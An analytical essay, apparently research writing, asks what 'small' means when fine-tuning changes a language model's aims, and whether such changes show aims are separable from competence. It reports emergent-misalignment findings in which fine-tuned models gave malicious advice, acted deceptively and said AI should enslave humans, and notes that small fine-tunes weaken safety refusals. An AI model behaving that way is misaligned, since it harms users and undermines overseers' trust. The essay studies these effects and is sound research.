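# Which measure of smallness matters when a change to a language model is called small

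## The claim that a small change shows separable aims

A large language model is a program that takes in a text and computes a probability for every token (a word or a fragment of a word) that might come next. Other software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the program again, so a chatbot's answer grows one token at a time. The probabilities depend on the program's weights, which are stored numbers, most of them arranged in large tables called matrices. The program multiplies a numerical encoding of the text by these matrices. A model with 8 billion weights counts as small. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them.

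Pre-training comes first and uses by far the most text. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the actual next tokens more probable. It does this by lowering the average of −log p(next token | text so far), a quantity that is zero when the model gives the true token a probability of 1 and grows without limit as that probability falls towards 0. Grammar, arithmetic, chemistry and the tone of forum posts all help predict the next token, so the model learns some of each. The result is a base model, which continues texts and has no settled character. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes such a model as able to play different characters by predicting what each of them might say.

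Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on far less data. Developers use it to turn a base model into an assistant, and other people use it to change the assistant again. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example answers. SFT uses the same loss function as pre-training but usually applies it only to the tokens of those answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and the algorithm makes the better-scoring ones more probable.

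The LessWrong post *What am I if not an AI* describes an experiment that used reinforcement learning to steer two assistants away from identifying as AIs, to see what persona would emerge. The training used about 200 questions about identity. A separate language model graded each answer from 0 to 100 on its handling of AI self-reference, its engagement and its coherence. The reward was a weighted sum of these scores, with 60% for self-reference and 20% for each of the others. It did not specify what the models should be instead of AIs.

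A prompt, the text a model receives before it answers, also changes the model's behaviour, but not its weights. With the same weights, a model can act as a patient tutor or a pirate, depending on the prompt. An intervention is any deliberate change to how a trained model behaves, whether by training, editing weights or prompting. The starting model is the model before the intervention.

### Orthogonality, and why fine-tuned models bear on it

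Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal can be. He called this the orthogonality thesis, after a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, where each point is a possible agent. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, so a system whose only final goal is to count grains of sand could still be highly intelligent.

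The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible. Bostrom adds in a footnote that it does not imply that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal would be easy in practice. Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, also describes a strong form, on which an intelligent agent with a given goal involves no difficulty beyond working out how to reach that goal. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts that a genius paperclip maximiser could exist. It denies that arbitrary goals of this sort would survive realistic training, competition and self-modification, because the machinery of intelligence acts on the goals it serves. Settling whether they would survive requires examining trained systems, since reasoning about possible minds is not enough.

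Fine-tuned models are attractive as evidence for orthogonality because a researcher can measure a model before and after fine-tuning and place both versions on Bostrom's graph of intelligence and goals. If the two versions have very different goals but the same level of intelligence, that looks like orthogonality in a real system.

Others draw the opposite conclusion from what models do before anyone tampers with them. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that a model which learns to mimic human argument takes on human values along with the facts, so the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models. It assigns zero probability to such a model offering the paperclip scenario as a satisfactory solution. In *Evidence of value convergence without RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), the base model Qwen 3 8B recommended against using a sentient alien species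 as unpaid labour in 82% of 50 trials, which the author takes as a direct challenge to orthogonality.

The trials are weak evidence because they cover only one fictional scenario and one 8-billion-parameter model. Even a consistent default doesn't show how much someone would have to change the model to get a different one. The zero has a similar limit, since it describes models before further fine-tuning, which is meant to change their probabilities. The dispute is therefore about the size of the change.

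### The inference in five steps

The usual example is emergent misalignment, broad misbehaviour after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful examples. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user. In conversations unrelated to programming, the models then gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and asserted that AI should enslave humans. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, though the same fine-tuned model sometimes behaved well.

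*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports a cleaner version of the effect. Small models fine-tuned on its three new datasets gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and coherent ones 99% of the time, compared with 6% and 69% before. The effect also appeared with a single rank-1 LoRA adapter. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the model and trains a small add-on for its weight matrices, and rank 1 is the smallest such add-on. Small fine-tunes can also weaken a model's safety refusals. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) and *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) both take this fragility as their starting point.

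From results like these one can argue as follows.

1. The intervention was small.
2. It changed the model's aims.
3. The model's competence survived.
4. So small a change could not have rebuilt the competence around new aims.
5. Therefore the model's aims are separable from its competence.

Here, an aim is an outcome that a system's behaviour steers towards across varied situations. Competence is the ability to bring about outcomes, whatever the system aims at. Separability is the degree to which a system's aims and its competence can each change without the other.

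The argument usually appears in a shorter form. *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, points out that a model will profess virtue if developers tune it "lightly" one way and vice if they tune it lightly another way. The page uses this to argue that having a concept of goodness is different from being driven by it. The argument depends heavily on the word "lightly", but the page gives no measure of it.

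Premise 2 rests largely on models' answers to questions. OpenAI, for instance, fine-tuned models on wrong answers in particular subject areas, asked them open-ended questions, and had a second language model judge what percentage of the replies were misaligned. A percentage of misaligned replies is weak evidence about which outcomes a system steers towards. Qureshi (2026), presenting an interview with Owain Evans, one of the researchers behind the insecure-code experiment, nevertheless describes the result as a change in a model's personality, values and goals. By contrast, *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* argues that fine-tuning removed GPT-4o's restraints and moved it back towards the underlying text predictor, which would mean that the fine-tuning installed no aim.

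A coherence score of 99% gives premise 3 only limited support, since a model can write coherent sentences and still have become worse at chemistry. Work on personality comes closer to testing the premise directly. *Persona Cartography* describes ten LoRA add-ons for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one to amplify and one to suppress each of the five standard personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Each add-on changed its own trait more than the others, though the traits were not fully independent. Most of the add-ons did little or no damage to capabilities. *The Geometry of Persona* (2025) makes the stronger claim that personality occupies its own directions inside a frozen Qwen-2.5 model, so that one can inject a personality and keep the model's intelligence. Part of its support for this geometry is a t-SNE plot, which cannot show that two directions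 are perpendicular because t-SNE does not preserve angles when it draws high-dimensional data on a flat page. A personality trait is also not the same as an aim, since an extraverted assistant and a reserved one may have the same aims.

Yudkowsky's own reading of the insecure-code result counts against the argument. In *On Emergent Misalignment*, the blogger thezvi quotes him calling the result possibly the best AI news of 2025 so far, because good things, including secure coding, seem to be getting "tangled up" with each other inside the model. Secure coding is partly a skill, so if he is right, the fine-tune changed some competence and some values together because the model represented them together.

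The argument depends most on premise 4, which gets the least attention. Somebody who doubts separability can accept the first three premises and reply that the training quickly rebuilt the model around something new. Premise 4 is meant to block this reply. The reasoning is that pre-training needed a vast amount of text to produce the competence, while the intervention used almost nothing, so the competence must already have been there, available to serve other aims. That comparison requires a unit that can measure both the intervention and the rebuilding that supposedly did not happen.

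### Six meanings of "small"

No such unit is in general use. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, examined a related idea, that a model learns nearly everything in pre-training and that later training only brings it to the surface. They found researchers defending it on three separate grounds: that a few examples suffice, that few parameters need to change, and that a good prompt can do the job with the weights frozen. They also saw no principled place to draw the line between a superficial change and a deep one, and chose to study the whole trade-off between size and performance. There are at least six candidates for what "small" means in premises 1 and 4:

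- Changed weights: how many of the stored numbers differ after the intervention, and by how much.
- Rank: the number of independent directions along which a change to a weight matrix acts.
- Intrinsic dimension: the smallest number of free coordinates in which training still reaches a stated share of full performance.
- Training examples: how many of them the intervention used.
- Description length: the number of bits it takes to specify the intervention to someone who already has the starting model.
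- Movement in behaviour: how far the model's outputs shift, often as a KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another.

Researchers already vary some of these measures on purpose. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* describes a rerun of the insecure-code experiment at 18 LoRA ranks, from 2 to 512, to test a hunch that misalignment would peak at an intermediate rank. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, 2026) shows that penalising KL divergence during training can make a model learn the narrow bad behaviour without becoming broadly misaligned.

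*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) relies on low dimension, starting from evidence that fine-tuning often works within a few effective directions. Suppose g is the gradient of the model's loss (its error) on some general ability, and Δθ is the change in the weights. For a small enough step, the loss on that ability changes by roughly the inner product ⟨g, Δθ⟩. If the product is zero, the ability is preserved to a first approximation. The method therefore removes from each safety update the part that lies along such gradients. The formula also implies that size alone is a poor guide to damage, because two changes of equal length can have very different effects depending on their direction.

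The six measures also rank particular cases differently. The identity experiment was tiny by number of prompts, about 200, but it used LoRA at rank 256, while the misaligned models described earlier needed only rank 1. A prompt changes no weights, so by a count of changed weights it is smaller than both. Someone can therefore easily establish premise 1 on one measure and defend premise 4 on another. For instance, a handful of examples shows that the intervention was easy to set up, but it takes a separate argument to show that the intervention could not have altered much inside the model.

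### Three questions to put to each measure

A count of the stored numbers that a change adds or alters can depend on how the change is saved, even when its effect on the model is the same. For example, a rank-1 add-on for a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns consists of one column and one row, 8,192 numbers in all. Merging it means multiplying the column by the row and adding the product to the original matrix, which changes up to 16.8 million stored numbers. Apart from rounding, the model computes the same thing whether the add-on is merged or kept in its own file.

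A measure should also compare interventions of different kinds, and several of the six cannot easily do so. A count of changed weights is zero for any prompt, whether it asks for politeness or cruelty. The number of training examples has no obvious value when somebody edits a weight by hand. Vergara-Browne and colleagues favour description length because it treats example sets, add-ons and prompts all as programs, whose lengths one can compare.

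The inference depends most directly on whether the chosen measure comes out small for changes of aim but large for changes of competence. Premise 4 assumes some contrast of this sort, since it treats aims as easy to swap and competence as hard to rebuild. Checking the contrast requires measurements of both kinds of change, but most of the experiments measure skills, and most use open models of up to 32 billion parameters. Vergara-Browne and colleagues, for example, tested mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction following on models of 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters. Extending such results to aims is a guess, as is extending them to the largest current models. Results on skills alone could still undermine the argument, however. If a fine-tune that gives a model a skill it lacked looks just as small, on the chosen measure, as one that turns it malicious, then a small result would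 not distinguish a change of aims from a change of competence, and premise 4 would be unsupported even if the first three premises were true.

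## What it means for aims to be separable from competence

The five-premise argument concludes that a model's aims are "separable" from its competence, and people use that word for at least four different claims:

- Possibility: a system could be as competent as this one and have other aims.
- Changeability: someone can change this system's aims and leave its competence as it was.
- Separate storage: one part of the system holds its aims and another part holds its competence.
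- Cheapness: changing the aims takes only a small intervention.

The orthogonality thesis, in both Yudkowsky's plain and strong versions, is only a claim about which agents can exist. He imagines an alien who credibly offers a million dollars of new wealth for every paperclip. People would easily work out how to make a great many. The alien's one-sentence offer would redirect a lot of human competence, but people would be making the paperclips for the money, so what they ultimately want might not have changed. A short prompt that redirects a chatbot trained to follow instructions might likewise leave its ultimate aims unchanged.

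Stuart Armstrong's essay *General purpose intelligence* concedes that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally, because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence. An agent that wants to be an idiot won't stay clever for long, and it is hard to see how it became clever. Armstrong sets such goals aside and defends the thesis for the rest. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that his wording invites a stronger reading. He probably meant that very few pairings of high intelligence and motivation are impossible, but a reader could easily think he meant that all pairings are about equally likely. Even if a pairing is possible, it doesn't follow that a particular model's aims are easy to change, and two toy agents show why.

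### Two agents on one grid

The first agent is a route-finding program on an open grid of 32 by 32 squares. It takes its destination as an input. At each step, it uses a map and a search procedure to find a shortest route to the destination, then makes the first move on that route. Changing the destination doesn't change the map or the search procedure.

Choosing one goal from a list of N takes log₂ N bits, because each bit halves the number of candidates. The grid has 1,024 squares, which is 2 to the power of 10, so ten bits are enough to send this agent to any of them. The agent's goal has its own place in the program, and so few bits can change it only because the program already has the map, the search procedure and an agreed numbering of the squares. A goal that isn't on the list, such as staying out of other people's way, would take more bits and probably new code.

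The second agent is a lookup table. For each square it stores one of four moves (up, down, left or right) that leads towards the top-right corner. At 2 bits a move, the table takes 2,048 bits. It reaches the corner as quickly as the route-finder does, and if the two break ties between equally short routes in the same way, nobody could tell them apart by watching them walk. But the table has nowhere to enter a different destination. To send the agent to the bottom-left corner, you would have to change every useful entry from "up" or "right" to "down" or "left".

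A table for the bottom-left corner could exist, so possibility holds, but that doesn't make the first table redirectable. Overwriting all 2,048 bits would replace the agent, and the new agent's competence would come from whoever worked out the new entries. Without a limit on the size of the intervention, changeability is true of everything, since one can always overwrite a model's weights with another model's. The claim is interesting only if much of the old machinery survives and serves the new aim.

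On an open grid, giving the whole table of moves a half-turn sends the agent to the bottom-left corner. In each square, the agent looks up the entry for the square directly opposite across the centre of the grid and makes the reverse of that move. A short instruction can therefore change the agent's aim even though no part of the table holds that aim. If the grid has walls, this works only if they look the same after a half-turn. Otherwise some of the new moves run into a wall, and somebody who can find routes has to compute new ones. Storing an aim separately doesn't guarantee that a new one will be short to specify, either. A building robot might keep its goal in a separate file, as a brick-by-brick plan of a city. Swapping the file is easy, but the new plan may run to gigabytes.

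Most trained networks probably lie somewhere between the route-finder and the table. Millidge (2023), in *Orthogonality is expensive*, argues that training a policy end to end on one reward pushes it towards the table, because the network learns what matters for that reward and ignores the rest. To be fully flexible, it would have to learn and keep information that is useless for its current goal but might help with another. This argument seems weaker for language models. They learn to predict text by people with many different goals, so information about how to reach those goals is useful to them from the start.

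### A maze network that an edit can redirect

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues looked for goals inside a network of 3.5 million parameters. The network receives a picture of a maze and chooses a move. Langosco and colleagues had trained it by reinforcement learning in mazes where the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 region at the top right. When the cheese can be anywhere, the network sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes heads for the top-right corner. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverge, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. A statistical model using three distances, such as the distance from the point of divergence to the cheese, predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy. The network therefore seems to have at least two aims, and the layout of the maze affects which one it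 follows.

About halfway through, the network computes 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers, 32,768 in all. Each grid is called a channel and each number an activation. Unlike weights, activations are computed afresh for every picture. Mini and colleagues picked out by eye 11 channels whose high values lay where the cheese was. To test them, they replaced the values in these channels with values from another maze. When the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, the most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, it changed in 11%. The second figure would be close to zero if the channels carried only the cheese's location.

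They then set a single activation in one channel to +5.5, at the point corresponding to a target they had chosen, and left all the weights alone. The network often went towards the target and ignored the real cheese. To measure this, they removed the cheese, aimed the network at each square in turn and calculated

P = (π(a₁) × π(a₂) × … × π(aₜ))^(1/t),

where π(aᵢ) is the probability that the network gave to the i-th correct move on the direct route and t is the number of moves. P is thus an average probability per step. In 13-by-13 mazes its mean over all squares was 0.647 with the single edit and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels.

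Neither number is a success rate. If P is 0.647 for a square ten steps away, the chance of walking there without a wrong or wasted move is 0.647 to the power of 10, about 1.3%. The network can recover from a wrong move, so it will arrive more often than that, but the edit clearly influences where the network goes without reliably controlling it.

The edits worked less well in larger mazes and when the target was further from the usual route to the top-right corner. When Mini and colleagues copied in activations from mazes with the cheese at the bottom right, the network usually still went to the top right. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any edit, which suggests that other, unidentified parts of the network also track the cheese. So a small edit could partly change the network's aims. Once the channel and strength of the edit are fixed, choosing one of 256 positions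 takes 8 bits, which is close to what the route-finder needs. The evidence that the aims are stored separately is weaker, and Mini and colleagues describe the goal representations as redundant and distributed.

It is also unclear whether the edit changed an aim. The edited numbers track where the cheese is, so perhaps the network was still heading for cheese and the edit changed only where the cheese appeared to be. Similarly, turning a road sign changes where a driver ends up without changing where she wants to go. One of the paper's experiments gives some support to this reading. While the network ran, Mini and colleagues subtracted a "cheese vector", the difference between the activations for a maze with cheese and for the same maze without it. This often had the same effect as deleting the cheese from the picture. A similar vector for the top-right corner looks more like an aim, because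 adding it drew the network further into the corner, although subtracting it did not keep the network away.

### One behaviour, many pairs of planner and reward

The maze network is small enough for researchers to examine its internal workings, but evidence about the aims of language models usually comes from their answers. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that behaviour alone can establish little about an agent's aims. The paper is about human preferences, but its mathematics applies to any agent.

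A policy π gives the agent's action in every state. A reward function R gives every action in every state a value between −1 and 1. A planner p takes a reward function and produces a policy. The pair (p, R) is compatible with the agent if p(R) = π. Roughly, R represents the agent's aims and p represents its competence, including its biases and mistakes. The first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that ignores its reward function and always outputs π. So even an observer who knows what the agent would do in every possible state cannot rule out any reward function from behaviour alone.

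The usual remedy is Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it. They then give three absurd pairs that are about as simple as any:

- (p_π, 0): the agent values nothing, and its planner outputs π whatever the reward.
- (p_g, R_π): the agent gets a reward of 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else, and its planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
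- (−p_g, −R_π): the agent gets −1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else, and its planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Each of these pairs takes only a few lines of code on top of π. Applying p to R in any compatible pair gives π, so no pair can be much simpler than π. The absurd pairs are therefore at most a small constant more complex than the simplest pair. A pair that people would find reasonable is probably longer, because it has to contain facts about the agent's biases. For example, Ariely and colleagues found that the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable pair has to specify how strong that bias is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

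Every pair (p, R) also has a mirror image (−p, −R), where −p is the planner that does with R what p would do with −R. The two pairs produce exactly the same behaviour, and describing the second takes only two extra minus signs. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish an agent that is good at pursuing something from one that is equally bad at pursuing the opposite.

Suppose a fine-tuned model starts giving dangerous medical advice. It may have acquired a harmful aim and kept its competence, or kept its helpful aim and become worse at medicine. Both explanations fit the transcripts. When a model says AI should enslave humans, the second kind of explanation sounds silly because of what people assume about the mistakes a well-meaning system makes. Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions normative and argue that observation alone can't supply them.

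Their argument has attracted two main replies. One is that it proves too much, since the same reasoning would make simplicity useless in physics, which nobody concludes. A physicist could "explain" the history of the universe with an empty starting state and laws that list everything that ever happens. Defenders answer that physics divides naturally into laws and starting conditions, whereas behaviour has no natural division into planner and reward.

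The other, better reply is that the absurd pairs all contain a copy of π, and the shortest way to write down π may be to write down the true planner and the true reward. The true pair would then be the simplest. The theorems don't rule this out, and Armstrong and Mindermann offer only informal arguments that the reasonable pair is more complex. But the true pair would be shorter by only a few symbols, and the choice of programming language can easily reverse that. So even if the reply is right, simplicity is a poor way to tell whether a fine-tune changed a model's aims or its competence.

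All compatible pairs predict the same actions, so the choice between them makes no difference for predicting behaviour. It does matter for finding out what would satisfy the agent, which *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* gives as the purpose of attributing preferences. The paper contrasts this with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's recommendation to treat a thing as having beliefs and desires when that helps to predict it. The choice also matters for separability, because different pairs imply different things about what happens after an intervention. If the route-finder's true planner were p_π, a new destination would not change its moves. Typing in a new destination and seeing the moves change therefore refutes p_π, which observation alone could not do. This experiment is possible because the route-finder has a known place for the destination. Whether large networks have anything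 like it is disputed.

### Whether networks contain goals as distinct parts

Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* describes how some analyses treat a model as having a "goal-achieving engine" and a separate "goal slot", so that changing the slot's contents immediately directs the engine towards a new goal. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) argue against this picture, which they think underlies many worries about AI. They call the view behind it goal realism. They prefer goal reductionism, the view that a network learns many rules of thumb that apply in different contexts, and that "goal" is a label people put on the resulting behaviour.

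Belrose and Pope have two main arguments against a separate slot for a system's objective. The first is that training a whole network end to end generally works better than assembling it from reusable modules, and they quote Millidge on the drawbacks of flexibility. The second is that the objective in the slot might not determine what the system aims for. They imagine a hospital system that asks a language model for N plans for an operation, has a classifier estimate how likely each is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest score. The classifier is a separate part that an engineer could replace. Yet Belrose and Pope expect that a very large N would produce plans that merely fool the classifier, such as one where the staff clean the operating theatre forever and never operate. If they are right, the system's aims depend on the language model's suggestions as well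 as on the classifier, so replacing the classifier might not change those aims as intended.

Critics reply that end-to-end training can still produce a modular result, just as evolution produced animals with hearts and livers without a modular plan. They add that a reductionist could equally identify goals with a mechanism inside the network or with patterns in its behaviour. A positive argument for goal slots is that hard problems break down into subproblems, and one general procedure that takes each subproblem as an input is a compact way to solve many of them. Training might find such a procedure because it is compact. Even a proponent of this argument doubts that it holds for current architectures, and neither side has a rigorous definition of "search" or "module" that would settle the matter.

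Some of the disagreement comes from assuming at the outset that there is a slot for the goal. One commenter on the essay imagines a program that begins "The goal is" and continues with whatever random bits are in memory. Such a program would be short and would have an arbitrary goal, but the blank after "is" already supplies the slot. Belrose has since explained that the essay attacked goal realism as a fallback. Its main target was the practice of treating all possible goals as equally likely, and if that practice is invalid, the argument from counting goals fails whatever goals turn out to be. The dispute continues in a May 2026 post, *Counting arguments in AI safety*, which again objects to spreading probability evenly over the goals a superintelligence might have, while granting that ignorance should leave people uncertain about those goals.

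The maze network partly supports both sides. It contains numbers that track a goal, and changing them redirects the network, so its goals are more than labels for its behaviour. But those numbers are spread over at least 11 channels, and the layout of the maze affects which goal prevails, much as reductionists would expect. The dispute also matters less for changeability than it may seem, because a short instruction redirects the lookup table on an open grid even though the table has no goal slot.

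### Testing for a double dissociation

Experiments on language models can test changeability more directly than the other claims, and neuropsychology has a suitable standard of evidence. If a brain injury damages a patient's speech but not her understanding, the reason may be that speech is easier to damage. A second patient with the reverse pattern makes that explanation much less likely. Psychologists call such a pair of cases a double dissociation.

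Testing whether a language model's aims are separable from its competence requires one intervention that changes its aims but not its competence, and another that does the reverse. Most of the evidence for separability comes only from the first kind of intervention, and may just reflect a sensitive test of aims and an insensitive test of competence. If a model scores 99% on an easy exam before fine-tuning and 98% afterwards, it may have lost considerable competence that the exam didn't measure. The second kind of intervention checks for this, because the same exam must detect a real loss or gain of competence.

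The test should cover several aims and several skills, because some pairs, such as politeness and long division, might be separable in any system, while others, such as honesty and careful reasoning, might not be. Each intervention should change its target by much more than the variation between repeated runs, and everything else by no more than that variation. The skill tests should also include tasks that serve the new aim, since passing a chemistry exam doesn't show that a model that turned malicious is competent at malice. The maze network does worst on this requirement, because its skill at finding routes carried over only partly to targets away from its usual path.

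The route-finder passes both halves of the test. Giving it a new destination changes its aim and leaves its search intact, and limiting the search to three steps ahead makes it worse at reaching any destination without changing which one it heads for. For the maze network, there is only partial evidence for the first half, covering a single skill, and no example of an edit that damages navigation without changing the choice of target. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay recounts another result from Langosco and colleagues, in which an agent trained on a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level learned to go right instead of collecting the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed the problem. The two training runs show that similar training can produce different aims, but they don't show that one finished agent could have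 been turned into the other.

This test still faces Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because somebody has to decide beforehand which scores count as aims and which as skills. A refusal to answer a chemistry question could count as either. That decision is a normative assumption, and the experimenter should state it before seeing the results. The experimenter also has to measure both interventions in the same unit to compare their sizes.

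## How many weights change, and by how much

The most literal way to size up an intervention is to compare the model's weights before and after it. Write θ⁰ for the n weights of the starting model, θ¹ for the weights afterwards, and Δ = θ¹ − θ⁰ for the difference. The share of changed weights is

‖Δ‖₀ / n,

where ‖Δ‖₀ is the number of entries in Δ that aren't zero. This count ignores how far each weight moved. Three common norms take the distance into account:

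- L1 norm: ‖Δ‖₁ = Σ|Δᵢ|, the sum of the distances that the individual weights moved.
- L2 norm: ‖Δ‖₂ = √(ΣΔᵢ²), the straight-line distance between the old and new weights.
- Spectral norm: for a change ΔW to one weight matrix, the largest value of ‖ΔW x‖₂ over all inputs x of length 1. It is the most that the change can shift the matrix's output for an input of that length.

These can disagree by a lot. Take three changes to a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns:

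| Change | Weights changed | L1 | L2 | Spectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 to a single weight | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Add 1/4,096 to every weight | 16.8 million | 4,096 | 1 | 1 |
| Add or subtract 1/4,096 at random, for every weight | 16.8 million | 4,096 | 1 | about 0.03 |

All three changes have the same L2 norm, but the random one has a much smaller spectral norm because its positive and negative entries largely cancel for any input.

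### Reinforcement learning seems to leave most weights alone

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning. It found that reinforcement learning had changed only about 5% to 30% of the weights, although it could adjust all of them. Supervised fine-tuning had changed 85% to 94%. The pattern held for seven training algorithms. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a very large reasoning model, 86% of the weights were the same after about 8,000 training steps.

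This means that reinforcement learning left most of the model's stored weights unchanged, but whether a weight counts as changed depends on how the computer stores it. All of these models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. The gaps between the numbers it can store are wider for larger numbers.

Mukherjee and colleagues treated two bfloat16 values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, and for some models the result depends heavily on that choice. With a tolerance of 0.00000001 instead, the share of weights counted as changed rises from 19.2% to 47.5% in one mathematics model and from 4% to 28% in Eurus-7b-kto, but it hardly changes in deepseek-math-7b-rl. A fixed tolerance suits bfloat16 badly. Near 0.001, for example, the storable numbers are about 0.0000076 apart, so a weight can move to the next one and still count as unchanged.

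In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the count on a newer set of models, with a tolerance proportional to the weight and chosen so that two values count as equal only if they are identical bit for bit. By this better count, reinforcement learning had changed between 8% and 64% of the weights, which doesn't fit the earlier range of "5 to 30 percent" but is still less than the 81% to 99% changed by SFT.

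### How rounding hides an update

Most of the weight changes in a training step disappear when the weights are rounded. Training software usually keeps a master copy of the weights in float32, a more precise 32-bit format, and rounds it to bfloat16 each time it runs the model. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) compared the rounded weights from one training step to the next. About 99% of them kept the same bfloat16 value after each step, even though about 99% of the weights had received a non-zero gradient.

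The explanation starts with Adam, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight updates. Leaving out a tiny constant, it changes a weight by

η × m̂ / √v̂,

where η is the learning rate, m̂ is a running average of that weight's gradients and v̂ is a running average of their squares. If the gradient stays steady, the fraction is 1 or −1, so the weight moves by η however large or small the gradient is. In reinforcement learning, η is typically about 0.000003.

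Miahi and Belilovsky's rule of thumb is that an update to a weight w is invisible in bfloat16 if it is smaller than about |w|/256. A weight of 0.02 therefore has to shift by about 0.00008 before the change is visible, which takes about 26 steps of 0.000003 in one direction. The rule is approximate. The numbers bfloat16 can store near 0.02 are 0.000122 apart, so a weight that starts exactly on one of them has to move half that distance, which takes about 20 steps. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, 97.6% of the weights are larger in magnitude than 0.00077, the size at which a step of 0.000003 equals |w|/256, so by this rule a single step is invisible in them.

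The float32 copy adds up the hidden steps, so a weight that keeps drifting in one direction eventually crosses a rounding boundary. A weight that was already close to a boundary can cross it in a single step, and one that wanders back and forth may never visibly change. The 99% figure for a single step is therefore compatible with Mukherjee and colleagues' lower figures for whole training runs.

The share of weights that change per training step depends heavily on the number format. In *SparseRL-Sync*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this share in four formats for one reinforcement learning run on Qwen3-30B-A3B. It was 99.5% in float32, 2.4% in FP16 (a 16-bit format with finer precision than bfloat16), 0.6% in bfloat16 and 0.07% in the 8-bit format FP8. They also found that at least 98% of bfloat16 weights stayed the same per step in models from 8 to 671 billion parameters.

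The result also depends on whether one counts individual weights or blocks of weights. Hu and colleagues found that about 94% of the model's blocks contained at least one changed weight after each step. Someone who counted blocks would conclude that reinforcement learning changes nearly the whole model.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) repeated their training in float32 to test whether sparse weight updates help a model learn. The resulting models performed just as well, and their updates were not sparse at all. The paper reports this only briefly, but it fits the other measurements. If two models perform equally well and one has several times as many changed weights, the extra changed weights can't be a sign that the training did more.

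### The training data also matter

Mukherjee and colleagues instead attribute the sparsity mainly to training on in-distribution data, meaning answers the model was already fairly likely to give. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, so the data are automatically in-distribution, and learning from them should require little change.

Their best evidence comes from cases that separate the effect of the data from that of the algorithm. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with SFT on its own correct answers, about 90% of the weights stayed the same, similar to reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, changed over 90% of the weights when the data was unfamiliar, but only 19% when the model had first been through SFT on similar data. An explicit penalty for moving away from the starting model didn't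 explain the sparsity, since 69.8% of the weights stayed the same with the penalty and 68.8% without it.

Rounding alone can't explain these contrasts, because all of the models were in bfloat16. But some of the comparisons use models that other teams trained, so the learning rates and other settings may also have differed. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate during reinforcement learning, the sparsity largely disappeared.

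The two accounts fit together fairly well if the data affect how far and how steadily the weights drift, and the number format determines how much of the drift is visible. Mukherjee and colleagues' suggestion that familiar answers call for only small updates probably needs changing, because Adam largely cancels out the size of the gradient. Whether the gradients have consistent signs may matter more. If the signs keep changing, m̂ stays near zero and the weight barely moves. Miahi and Belilovsky list this as a moderately common cause of invisible updates, although they didn't measure the ratio m̂/√v̂ during training.

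Researchers also dispute which weights visibly change. Mukherjee and colleagues found that two runs differing only in their random seed shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with 37% expected by chance. Zhu and colleagues found a similar overlap between runs with different data and algorithms, and conclude that the structure of the pre-trained model steers the updates. As evidence, they rearranged two layers without changing what the model computed, and the overlap in those layers fell to chance.

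Rounding could produce some of this overlap by itself. Small weights need only small updates to change visibly, and two runs from the same starting model begin with the same small weights. Zhu and colleagues found that visible changes are more common among small weights. Their rearrangement doesn't rule this explanation out, because it also mixed weights together, which probably changed which ones were small. They argue that precision can't be the full explanation, because the training software keeps its running averages in float32. The starting model probably has some influence on where the changes occur, but the share of changed weights is poor evidence of how much the model changed.

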